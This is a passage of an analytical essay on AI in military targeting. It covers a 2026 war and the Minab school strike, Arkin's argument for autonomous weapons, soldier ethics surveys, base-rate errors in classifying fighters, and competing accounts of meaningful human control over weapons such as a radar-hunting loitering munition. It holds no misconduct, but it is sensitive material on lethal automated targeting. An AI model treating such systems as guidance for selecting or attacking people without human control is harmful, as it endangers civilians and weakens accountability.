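Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the campaign, said in a statement reported by DefenseScoop that advanced AI tools turned processes that had taken hours or days into seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The "seconds" refer to processing, so we cannot tell from them how long anyone spent on an approval. Other commanders distinguish between software that supports an attack and software that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill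 chain,’ not control it*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also rejects the claim that people had left the loop.

Critics doubt that human approval is enough. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets were legitimate. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington that September made a similar point.

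On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli writes that preliminary findings point to targeting data about nine years old. The building had once belonged to a military compound next door. Oktenli argues that the compressed cycle removed the time in which someone would have checked.

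That is plausible but unproven. Without any such software, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of mistaken information, so slower staffs also skip checks. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that software which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. Whatever the cause at Minab, the enemy's speed cannot have contributed, because the school had been there for years.

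### Who set the pace?

The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they also chose the tempo of the first day. They had military reasons to start fast, because surprise does not last, mobile launchers move, and a launcher destroyed early cannot fire back. The enemy therefore imposed some of the speed, but more for some targets than for others.

An army that saves labour with targeting software can use the gain to employ fewer people, attack more targets or check each target more thoroughly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Feldstein thinks that armed forces are using these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces tried it early on.

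Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* also treats pursuing speed as a choice. Its author had attended a Pentagon war game about a decade earlier and saw a "techno-philosophy" gaining unquestioned adherents. This is one participant's impression, but it fits Cooper's stated aim of deciding "faster than the enemy can react", which describes an advantage he wanted rather than a deadline he had to meet.

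The premise that the slower side loses is reasonable for a ship facing a missile, but the Iran war gives it much less support as a claim about wars. Cooper said that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But O'Connor cites reports that Cooper told Washington in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the pace and scale of strikes for victory. Wiener's example of a machine that wins its war game on points involves the same mistake.

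AI can also give aircrews more time to decide by speeding up warnings rather than the engagement decision itself. Brennan cites an American general who said AI had cut the time needed to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### When both sides automate

A weapon that responds within seconds is more dangerous when the opponent's weapon does too. Suppose two hostile patrols have automatic systems, and each answers every shot with an average of 1.5 shots after a two-second delay. Positive feedback turns one mistaken shot into 1.5, then 2.25, and then about 440 by the fifteenth reply, 30 seconds later, if both sides have enough ammunition. If each side answered every shot with an average of half a shot, the exchange would die out. Officers who needed an hour for each reply would take 15 hours to reach 440, and someone would probably have telephoned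 the other side before then.

Fast automated systems already react to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs sold to each other. Software at a Chicago exchange then paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two armies at war have no shared authority that could pause the systems on both sides.

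There is no well-documented case of a war that began in this way. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November 2026 that new military technology raised the risk of escalation. But he spoke for a government at war, and he named no such incident in the remarks O'Connor quotes. Automatic defence may even calm a crisis, since a navy whose ship stops a missile has no dead sailors to avenge. The danger comes mainly from systems that fire back at the attacker. A navy could let a computer intercept incoming missiles and still require an officer's approval before anyone fires at the base that launched them.

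### Deciding earlier, within limits, or more slowly

Advance authorisation lets people make the decision earlier, when they have time to think. Hill did this for the English coast in 1944. Oktenli's example is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes. Planners had matched the weapons to the targets long before, so the crews had little left to decide. Oktenli concedes that few operations are so easy to plan in advance, but wants every system to include a point where someone must confirm that the data are current.

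Without that confirmation, an early decision becomes outdated. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a list change their use each year, about 17 per cent of the entries are wrong after nine years, and a commander who approved the list in advance has approved those entries too.

Limits on place and time make an advance decision safer. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count them among the practical elements of human control. If six civilian aircraft cross an area every hour, on average one will cross while an automatic mode runs for ten minutes, and 144 will cross if it runs all day. A captain could also restrict automatic fire to fast objects within 50 metres of the sea. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was at 13,500 feet and would have been far above that limit. However, the restriction would also exclude missiles that dive from high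 altitude.

Armed forces can also slow down. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Allied forces already have a weaker check, the "red card", which lets a national commander refuse to take part in a strike. Oktenli points out that this commander needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis.

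The usual objection to waiting for a human decision is that an opponent who does not wait will win. Task & Purpose, for instance, asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people with AI. The objection is serious for the ship with 38 seconds, but much weaker for a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for nine years, because an hour's delay usually only postpones the strike by an hour.

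## Would machines choose targets better than soldiers do?

The argument from speed is compatible with the view that people choose targets better than machines when they have enough time. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, argues that people often choose badly and that robots could one day do better. His argument has four steps:

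1. Soldiers break the laws of war, often because they are afraid, angry or exhausted.
2. Robots do not become afraid, angry or exhausted.
3. Engineers could build robots that apply the laws of war.
4. Such robots could therefore do less harm to civilians than soldiers do.

In another paper, Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target "without human initiation nor confirmation", so he means weapons with no person in the loop. He distrusts people's judgement about whom to attack, whereas wartime engineers who distrusted people mostly distrusted their tracking and arithmetic. Arkin is an academic making a case rather than a planner writing a specification, though the US Army Research Office partly funded work by him.

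Arkin gives six reasons why robots might outperform soldiers, though he does not expect robots to be perfect and says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. Armed forces could get most of these benefits while a person still decided whom to attack.

| Arkin's reason | Could a person still decide? |
|---|---|
| A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Yes, by remote control |
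| It can have better sensors | Yes, if the sensors report to a person |
| It has no fear or anger | Partly, since a distant operator is safe but may still be angry |
| It need not distort new data to fit what it expects, as the Vincennes crew may have done | Partly, if software points out data that contradict the operator |
| It can combine more information faster | Yes, unless the attack lasts only seconds |
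| It can watch soldiers and report violations | Yes, and it needs no weapon to do so |

Arkin himself worries that remote control makes it easier for operators who bomb Afghanistan from Nevada to forget that they are killing people.

Emotion also holds soldiers back from killing. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance to. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if it is even partly right, a weapon without emotions also lacks the reluctance to kill that is common among soldiers.

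The conclusion also depends on how often armed forces would use such robots. If robots halved the average number of civilian deaths per attack but an army carried out three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent.

### What the Army asked its troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that an Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. The survey included questions about ethics for the first time, at the request of commanders who wanted to improve training. The answers were anonymous.

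| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |

The figures on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the other figures come from Arkin's summary. Arkin also reports that 17 per cent of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

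About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) found that 13 per cent of soldiers reported damaging property, 6 per cent reported hitting or kicking, and 6 per cent said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. They also put the share of soldiers who would report a killing at 44 per cent instead of 55. A news report from the time, Jelinek (2007), *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, gives the higher figure.

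These answers are disturbing, but they are little evidence of how soldiers choose targets. The published questions about conduct covered insults, property, blows and the rules of engagement, but not whether the respondent had unlawfully shot anyone. A robot that only decides when to fire would not stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner. Arkin also cites a more relevant study of Vietnam, in which all the men in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. But those figures don't separate the men who only witnessed atrocities from those who took part in killings.

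The survey also cannot show how common misconduct was among all American troops in Iraq. Jelinek reports that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), which repeated the survey a year later with almost the same methods, warns that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that the sample was not random. Some of those who did not agree that noncombatants deserve respect may have chosen the middle of the five-point scale rather than disagreed. Soldiers may have hidden misconduct despite the promise of anonymity, and each had to judge for himself what was "not necessary". The questions about units could also overcount misconduct, because thirty members of a platoon might all report the same incident.

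The evidence on causes partly supports Arkin. In the 2006 survey, troops who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. Soldiers were also tired, averaging 5.6 hours of sleep a day in the 2007 survey. But when Warner and colleagues analysed a later sample and allowed for several factors at once, only exposure to combat, and not post-traumatic stress, clearly predicted mistreatment. Combat may lead to misconduct through anger, which Warner's team did not measure, or through the example of other soldiers.

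Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horrors of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues tested whether training helped in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Officers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about film clips, including a scene from *Platoon* in which American soldiers attack villagers. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who would report a unit member for killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

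The researchers had no untrained group for comparison over the same months, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, the result makes the survey a poor baseline for Arkin's comparison. He compares a robot that engineers might build one day with soldiers as they were in 2006, even though an armed force could also improve its soldiers.

### Precision is not accuracy

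An attack can go wrong because the weapon misses the chosen point or because someone chose the wrong point. If the two are independent,

chance of hitting a legitimate target = chance of hitting the chosen point × chance that the point is a legitimate target.

Suppose a missile hits its chosen point 90 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the chosen points are legitimate targets. Then 54 per cent of launches (0.9 × 0.6) hit a legitimate target. A missile that never missed would raise this only to 60 per cent, and would also increase the share of launches that hit the wrong target from 36 to 40 per cent.

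Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, argues that advocates of automated targeting systematically treat a weapon's precision as evidence that its target is legitimate. In her view, the choice of targets has become less certain as weapons have improved, because American forces hunting suspected terrorists could no longer look for a uniform. They relied on profiles of behaviour and ethnicity, and on records of who communicated with whom. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, applies her argument to drone warfare more broadly and adds that targeting data are biased towards action.

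One of Suchman's examples is a 2010 American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed 23 unarmed Afghans. Many people in different places had been studying drone video to positively identify a threat. Suchman cites the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who argues that a sharper picture would probably not have helped, because the viewers already felt that the people they were watching were dangerous.

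The Uruzgan strike supports Suchman's distinction, but Arkin could also cite it, since people misread the video. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz cite research by Larry Lewis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to human misidentification. Better identification might have saved many of those people, far more than a more precise missile would have.

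Whether software can identify people better than soldiers can depends partly on who defines a target. Software trained on examples learns the labels people gave them. If analysts labelled men as insurgents because they had phoned an insurgent, a program could reproduce those labels with a measured accuracy of 100 per cent and still mark people who were not insurgents, such as the insurgent's cousin or dentist.

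### When real targets are rare

Even with correct labels, software that is nearly always right can be wrong about most of the people it marks as fighters, because civilians far outnumber fighters, just as friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles for the Patriот batteries in Iraq. In a city district of 100,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a program that classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly would mark 99 fighters and 999 civilians as fighters.

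| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the district | 100 | 99,900 |
| Marked as fighters | 99 | 999 |

The program correctly marks 99 fighters and wrongly marks 999 civilians as fighters, so 91 per cent of the 1,098 people it marks are civilians. For nine out of ten marks to be right, it could wrongly mark only about 11 civilians, or one in 9,000 instead of one in 100.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If another program with the same accuracy checked the 1,098 people, and its errors were unrelated to the first program's, it would leave about 98 fighters and 10 civilians on the list. But if both programs had learned from the same mislabelled records, the second would repeat most of the first's errors. An officer who trusts the list might repeat them too.

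The same arithmetic applies to people. A soldier who was right 99 per cent of the time would also accuse 999 civilians after judging everyone in the district. But no soldier could judge everyone, whereas software can easily check them all, including the many nobody had any reason to suspect.

Rarity matters much less on a front line. If nine in ten tank-shaped objects beyond a certain river are enemy tanks, a machine with the same accuracy would be right about almost 99.9 per cent of the objects it marks as enemy tanks.

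### What better machines might overcome

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. According to Renic and Schwarz, Suchman and the roboticist Noel Sharkey argue that autonomous weapons cannot follow either rule.

Machines already recognise some kinds of target. Suchman's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in October 2023 Ukrainian technologists said their drones could identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. A tank is a military object whoever is driving it. But a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his goats, or a soldier trying to surrender, and only the first is a lawful target. Telling them apart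 depends on what the man is doing and what has just happened around him, as well as what he looks like.

Artificial intelligence has made progress on another of Arkin's unsolved problems, turning the laws of war into something a machine could reason with. He expected engineers to do this with formal logic, but current language models can read a rule in ordinary English and apply it to a case described to them. This helps much less if the description is wrong. If a report says "an armed man, advancing" when the man is carrying a shovel, the model will reason as if he were armed.

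Outsiders cannot easily judge how well current military systems tell civilians from fighters because, as Suchman points out, the United States and its allies do not publish the necessary details. She cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1 per cent of the software's predictions matched reported crimes. That result is a reason to be wary of sellers' claims, but forecasting crimes is a different task from recognising a person in view. A useful test would give soldiers and software the same scenes and the same time to decide, then count the civilians each would have attacked and the fighters each would have missed. The Army survey did not measure how often soldiers make these errors, so the comparison lacks human figures too.

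Proportionality is difficult in another way. Suppose an attack on an ammunition store would probably kill three civilians. Software might estimate that number better than an officer could, but it cannot measure how many lives the store is worth. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that officers can't measure this either, and that a commander could set a strict limit in advance, such as no expected civilian deaths. A robot might apply that limit more consistently than a frightened platoon. A less strict limit is harder to set in advance because the store's value changes. It may be high in the morning and almost nothing after a ceasefire that afternoon.

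Renic and Schwarz also warn that a system trained in one setting may fail when the data differ even slightly, and that because such systems improve by making errors, people may die while they learn. Soldiers make mistakes in unfamiliar places too. A robot that doesn't need to defend itself could hold fire whenever a scene differed too much from its training data, provided it could detect the difference. Robots with the same software would all misread a scene in the same way, whereas one soldier may correct another. But once an engineer found and fixed the fault, all the robots would improve.

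Better machines would weaken each of these objections, and some critics would still oppose autonomous weapons that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### Who answers for the mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his article *Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Suppose a robot with no person in the loop unexpectedly kills prisoners who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. The officer who sent it did not order the killing and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the robot makes no sense, because it cannot suffer or feel guilt. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so an army should not use a weapon that leaves nobody answerable.

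The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible. Renic and Schwarz summarise two versions of it. The ethicist Deane Baker argues that these weapons reflect the intentions of the people who decide to use them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that the weapons do not decide at all and "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". Arthur Samuel made much the same point against Wiener in 1960.

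Thompson Chengeta, another legal scholar, answers that if a machine makes every critical decision without human control, people have delegated the legal and ethical judgement to it. Renic and Schwarz add that engineers train modern systems on data instead of writing out every rule, so the people involved may not know what rules the system follows.

This is a good answer to Heller, but it does not excuse the commander. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack risks other people's lives, and a court can punish recklessness. If tests show that a robot wrongly attacks one civilian in every thousand encounters, an officer who uses it has accepted that rate, even without knowing which civilians it will attack. A state can also compensate victims when no one is guilty.

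The remaining gap in responsibility concerns accidents that no careful person could have foreseen, which can also happen without autonomous weapons. American investigators blamed neither the Vincennes crew nor the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Autonomous weapons could make such cases common, especially if officers can say that they relied on an approved machine. A state could prevent much of this by making a named officer answerable for each use, but that would be fair only if the officer had the information and authority to refuse.

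### Does it matter to the victim?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an automatic process, however accurate it is. He compares the decision to a legal judgement, in which a defendant is entitled to have a person weigh the evidence and consider whether the rule fits the case. Asaro thinks someone about to be killed is owed at least as much.

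Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, based his objection on dignity. In the passages that Renic and Schwarz quote, he writes that nobody should be treated as an object with only instrumental value or no value, and that a person facing a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

A defender of such weapons can reply that victims gain little from being killed by a person. The people under a B-52 in Vietnam could not appeal to its crew either, and a shell does the same thing to a body whether a gunner or a computer fires it. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation where robots would kill five, following Heyns's principle would mean five more civilian deaths, and the civilians at risk might reasonably prefer the robots.

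Renic and Schwarz accept that the wounds are the same but argue that the wrong lies in how the target was chosen. They say people should not be at the mercy of a system that cannot weigh their moral worth, even if humans, who can, often fail to do so. This explains why dignity might matter even without any benefit to the victim, just as a defendant can object to a correct verdict if it was decided by a coin toss. But if the wrong lies in killing someone whom nobody has considered as an individual, much of modern bombing shares it, and the B-52 becomes harder to defend too.

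In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow reviewed two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his critics. He found the case for regarding autonomous weapons as evil in themselves weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. The disagreement with Arkin is then about whether respect for people can outweigh the lives such weapons might save, which better technology cannot settle. It also concerns only weapons that attack people, since a ship's computer that shoots down an incoming missile violates nobody's dignity.

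### Killing without anger

Arkin's argument depends on the assumption that atrocities come mainly from passion. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In the Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a shooting party, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara's Defense Department measured success by body count, which encouraged American troops to count almost any Vietnamese person in ordinary rural clothes as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz also discuss Nazi Germany. They claim that a similar process can operate in milder forms, but state that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

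Renic and Schwarz describe that process with three terms from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Under authorisation, people obey an authority without consulting their own conscience. Routinisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, so people seldom ask whether to do it. Dehumanisation reduces the victims to members of a category. They find all three in the American drone programme, where an intelligence source said that a hunted person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Barack Obama later said that the programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war".

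They argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen each effect. Operators defer to a computer they cannot check, responsibility spreads among programmers and officers, and the system represents a person as a pattern of data. They quote Wiener, who feared organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods". In their view, soldiers are also harmed, because they lose the chance to act as moral agents.

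Arkin lists motives for killing civilians that he considers alien to artificial intelligence, including revenge, punishment, genocidal thinking and the belief that killing them will help win the war. Revenge often drives the soldier on the spot, but leaders can adopt the others as policy. This is a serious problem for Arkin because a robot can carry out a policy without sharing the motives behind it.

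A defender of autonomous weapons can point out that people carried out every historical killing that Renic and Schwarz describe, so human involvement was not enough to prevent them. Systems can also restrain violence, as Renic and Schwarz acknowledge when they praise the laws of war for binding soldiers regardless of their own judgement. A robot built not to fire on hospitals would apply such a rule without exception.

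However, people in these systems sometimes refused. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Engineers could perhaps build robots that refuse unlawful orders, but the armed force that buys them would decide whether to keep that feature. A government that meant to kill a whole category of people would leave it out and no longer have to find soldiers willing to carry out the order.

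## What would meaningful human control require?

Anyone who wants a person to decide each attack has to specify what that person must know and be able to do. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but decides almost nothing. In April 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for what that officer lacks. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group replied that this control had to be meaningful and apply to each individual attack.

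The group listed three requirements. The people responsible need enough information about the area, why a particular object has become a target, and what the weapon will do there. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be answerable for the result.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used it in *Autonomous weapons*, a November 2026 statement to governments. Diplomats also speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allowed neither.

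### A munition that hunts radars

The main accounts of meaningful human control are easier to compare on a single case. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army sends one, with no radio link, to spend two hours searching a 30-by-30-kilometre area for enemy air-defence radars. Israel's Harpy has worked roughly this way for decades.

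The munition carries a library of radar signals. When it detects one of them, it uses feedback to steer towards the source, then dives. Unlike any wartime gun drive, its software also determines which radar to attack and when.

At launch, the officer knows from intelligence that four enemy radars are in the square and that no civilian radar there uses a similar signal, but does not know which of the four will switch on. Ninety minutes later, the enemy moves a radar into a schoolyard and turns it on. The munition can detect the radar but cannot detect the displaced families sheltering in the schoolyard.

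A longer mission and a larger square both raise the risk of a wrong attack. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that something in the square changes enough to make an attack wrong. Over two hours the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. If the chance is also proportional to the area, limiting the mission to 20 minutes and the square to 10 kilometres on each side reduces it to about 0.4 per cent. With these limits the army misses more targets, because radar crews often stay silent for long periods, which is the reason for building a munition that waits.

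### Four accounts of control

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who then ran Article 36, developed the group's idea of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from two judgements they expect most people to share. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They then describe what control requires at each stage. Before an attack, it depends on testing, training, rules, and technology that is predictable and reliable. During the attack, the people using the weapon need accurate information and must be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, someone must be able to find out what happened and hold people to account.

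The radar hunter could do well on the first of these if engineers have tested it thoroughly against real signals. It does badly during the attack because nobody can call it back. There may also be a practical problem afterwards, because the munition destroys itself, and any recording of the signal it followed is lost unless it transmits the data first.

Roff and Moyes also worry about how broadly "an attack" can be defined. The laws of war place duties on the people who plan or decide on each attack. If an army can count everything that forty munitions do in an afternoon as one attack, a single approval covers dozens of strikes, and those people have little duty to consider each strike individually.

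Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, set a standard closer to existing military practice in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Under their standard, people should make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with its operators' training, should also give people effective control over its use. They caution against a standard so strict that many ordinary weapons would fail it. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it, for example, but few people conclude that they lacked control.

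On this account, the officer who launches the munition may well be in control, depending on whether the intelligence about the square stays accurate for two hours. It might in open desert, but probably would not in a district where families are fleeing the fighting. The comparison with artillery is also limited, because a shell lands within a minute or so of the decision, at a place somebody chose.

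Noel Sharkey, the roboticist, looks instead at what the person does. His chapter "Staying in the Loop" (2016) distinguishes five levels of supervision:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
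5. Software selects a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey wants the person at level one to understand the whole situation around the target, to have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and to be able to stop it quickly. He thinks level two can be acceptable if the person actually does this. He rejects level three because of automation bias, and he also rejects levels four and five.

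The radar hunter is at level five. Adding a radio link and a ten-second veto would move it only to level four. To satisfy Sharkey, the munition would have to report the radars it found, with pictures of their surroundings, and wait for an officer to choose. An enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming the link. Sharkey would accept that vulnerability, but most armies that buy such munitions expect jamming.

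In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. They draw on theories of free will in which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons, even when they are not deliberating at that moment. The first condition, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

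The munition fails the tracking condition because it would dive in the same way whether the schoolyard was full or empty, even though the officer's reason not to kill displaced families is much stronger than the reason to destroy radars. It could still pass the tracing condition if a properly trained officer launched it. Engineers might improve its tracking by adding a camera and having the munition break off its dive when the camera detects people nearby. That would increase human control in this sense, although no person would do anything new during the flight.

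The four accounts therefore disagree about which changes to the weapon would help. None of them covers this exact case, so the table shows how their conditions seem to apply.

| Account | As launched | With a ten-second veto by radio | Smaller square, 20 minutes, and a camera that makes it avoid people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Weak, because nobody can intervene | Better, if ten seconds is enough to understand the picture | Better prepared, but still nobody can intervene |
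| Horowitz and Scharre | Depends on how long the intelligence stays true | Slightly easier to satisfy | Much easier to satisfy |
| Sharkey | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Depends on whether the operator notices the families | Much better on tracking |

Sharkey's account is the easiest to check, because an inspector could find out whether a person chose the target. It would also reject a weapon that reliably avoided schools, and it is less clear about how well the person at level two has to choose. The philosophers' account identifies what goes wrong in the schoolyard better than the others, but it is harder to check, because "relevant moral reasons" could include almost anything and nobody has a test for how many a weapon must respond to.

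### Control spread across an organisation

All four accounts can lead people to picture one operator and one weapon. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces select targets, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that this picture was already wrong for ordinary air strikes. A commander sets objectives, analysts develop targets, other specialists choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians, and lawyers advise. A pilot may then release a guided bomb through cloud at coordinates someone else supplied, without seeing the building or knowing why it is on the target list. If control means that the person who releases the weapon has judged the target, many pilots lack it. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should start from the whole targeting process, in which control is already distributed among many people.

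For the radar-hunting weapon, this means looking beyond the person who launches it. One person compiled the signal library, another drew the square it would search, and an intelligence officer reported that the square contained no civilian radar of the same type. Together they may have exercised a good deal of judgement.

Ekelhof is right that an operator's screen is often the wrong place to look for the decision, but the organisation may still have made the decision badly, or not made it at all. In an ordinary planned strike, somebody in the chain has picked a particular building before the pilot takes off, whereas with the radar hunter nobody picks a particular radar at a particular place. When many people share the work, each can also assume that somebody else has checked. If the preliminary findings about the school at Minab are right, many people handled a target whose data were about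 nine years out of date.

### Meaningful human command

Some writers would rather locate responsibility in the orders a commander gives beforehand. S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), for example, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. A commander would work through the foreseeable situations with time to think, then authorise the system to act within stated conditions. Devitt intends this for operations too fast for anyone to follow, or so slow that nobody could stay alert.

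A directive for the radar hunter might specify the four types of radar, the boundaries of the square, zones around schools and hospitals that the munition must not enter, and the exact time the permission expires. The commander who signed it would be accountable for the result. The directive would resemble Air Marshal Hill's 1944 rules for the coastal guns, except that Hill's staff could change the rules by telephoning the batteries.

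The medical comparison is useful for thinking about timing but less useful for thinking about authority. Patients give up some control over their own bodies, while a commander's directive affects other people who have not agreed to it. A doctor can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, and may ask the family what the patient meant. A munition can apply only the conditions that someone was able to express in its software.

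Supporters can answer that command has always worked this way. No general approves every shot, and a careful order given in advance may protect civilians better than a hurried approval at the last moment. This reply is strong for the defence of a ship, where a person would otherwise have only a few panicked seconds to decide, but weaker for the radar-hunting munition, because the army using it could often keep a link open and chooses a design that is cheaper or harder to jam. The directive would also have to treat missing information as a reason to stop, for instance by making the munition break off its attack if its camera cannot see the ground.

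### Can an embedded operator still judge?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better procedures solve the problem. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), Schwarz argues that operators are part of the system they are supposed to control. They learn about the world through its data. Its categories shape what they can notice, its pace limits how long they can hesitate, and its apparent authority makes disagreement seem unreasonable. Moral judgement needs room for doubt and for considerations that nobody programmed in. Without that room, operators may still have the formal power to refuse but be unable to recognise reasons for refusing.

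Suppose the radar-hunting weapon had a link to a human operator. The operator's screen shows a signal type, a 94 per cent match and a ten-second countdown. It doesn't show displaced families unless an engineer thought to include them. The operator can therefore approve the attack without having to override a moral doubt, because nothing on the screen gave cause for one.

One reply is that engineers can change the screen, for example by showing the surroundings or by making "wait" as easy to select as "attack". Another is that people inside such systems have exercised judgement. Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer he had helped to operate, and the captain of the USS Sides reached the right conclusion about Iran Air 655 from a control room. A third is that the argument, like the objection from dignity, would also condemn much ordinary warfare at a distance, though Schwarz might well accept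 that.

These replies show that judgement is possible, but not that it is usual. The experiments on automation bias support Schwarz on this point, as does Bode and Watts's account of how small upgrades eroded control. Schwarz's argument is most convincing against treating a record of approvals as proof of control. Armed forces could gather better evidence by testing operators with false targets. If trainers inserted 50 false targets into 1,000 proposals and operators caught only 10 of them, the test would show that the approval step was stopping one error in five.

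### What the American directive requires

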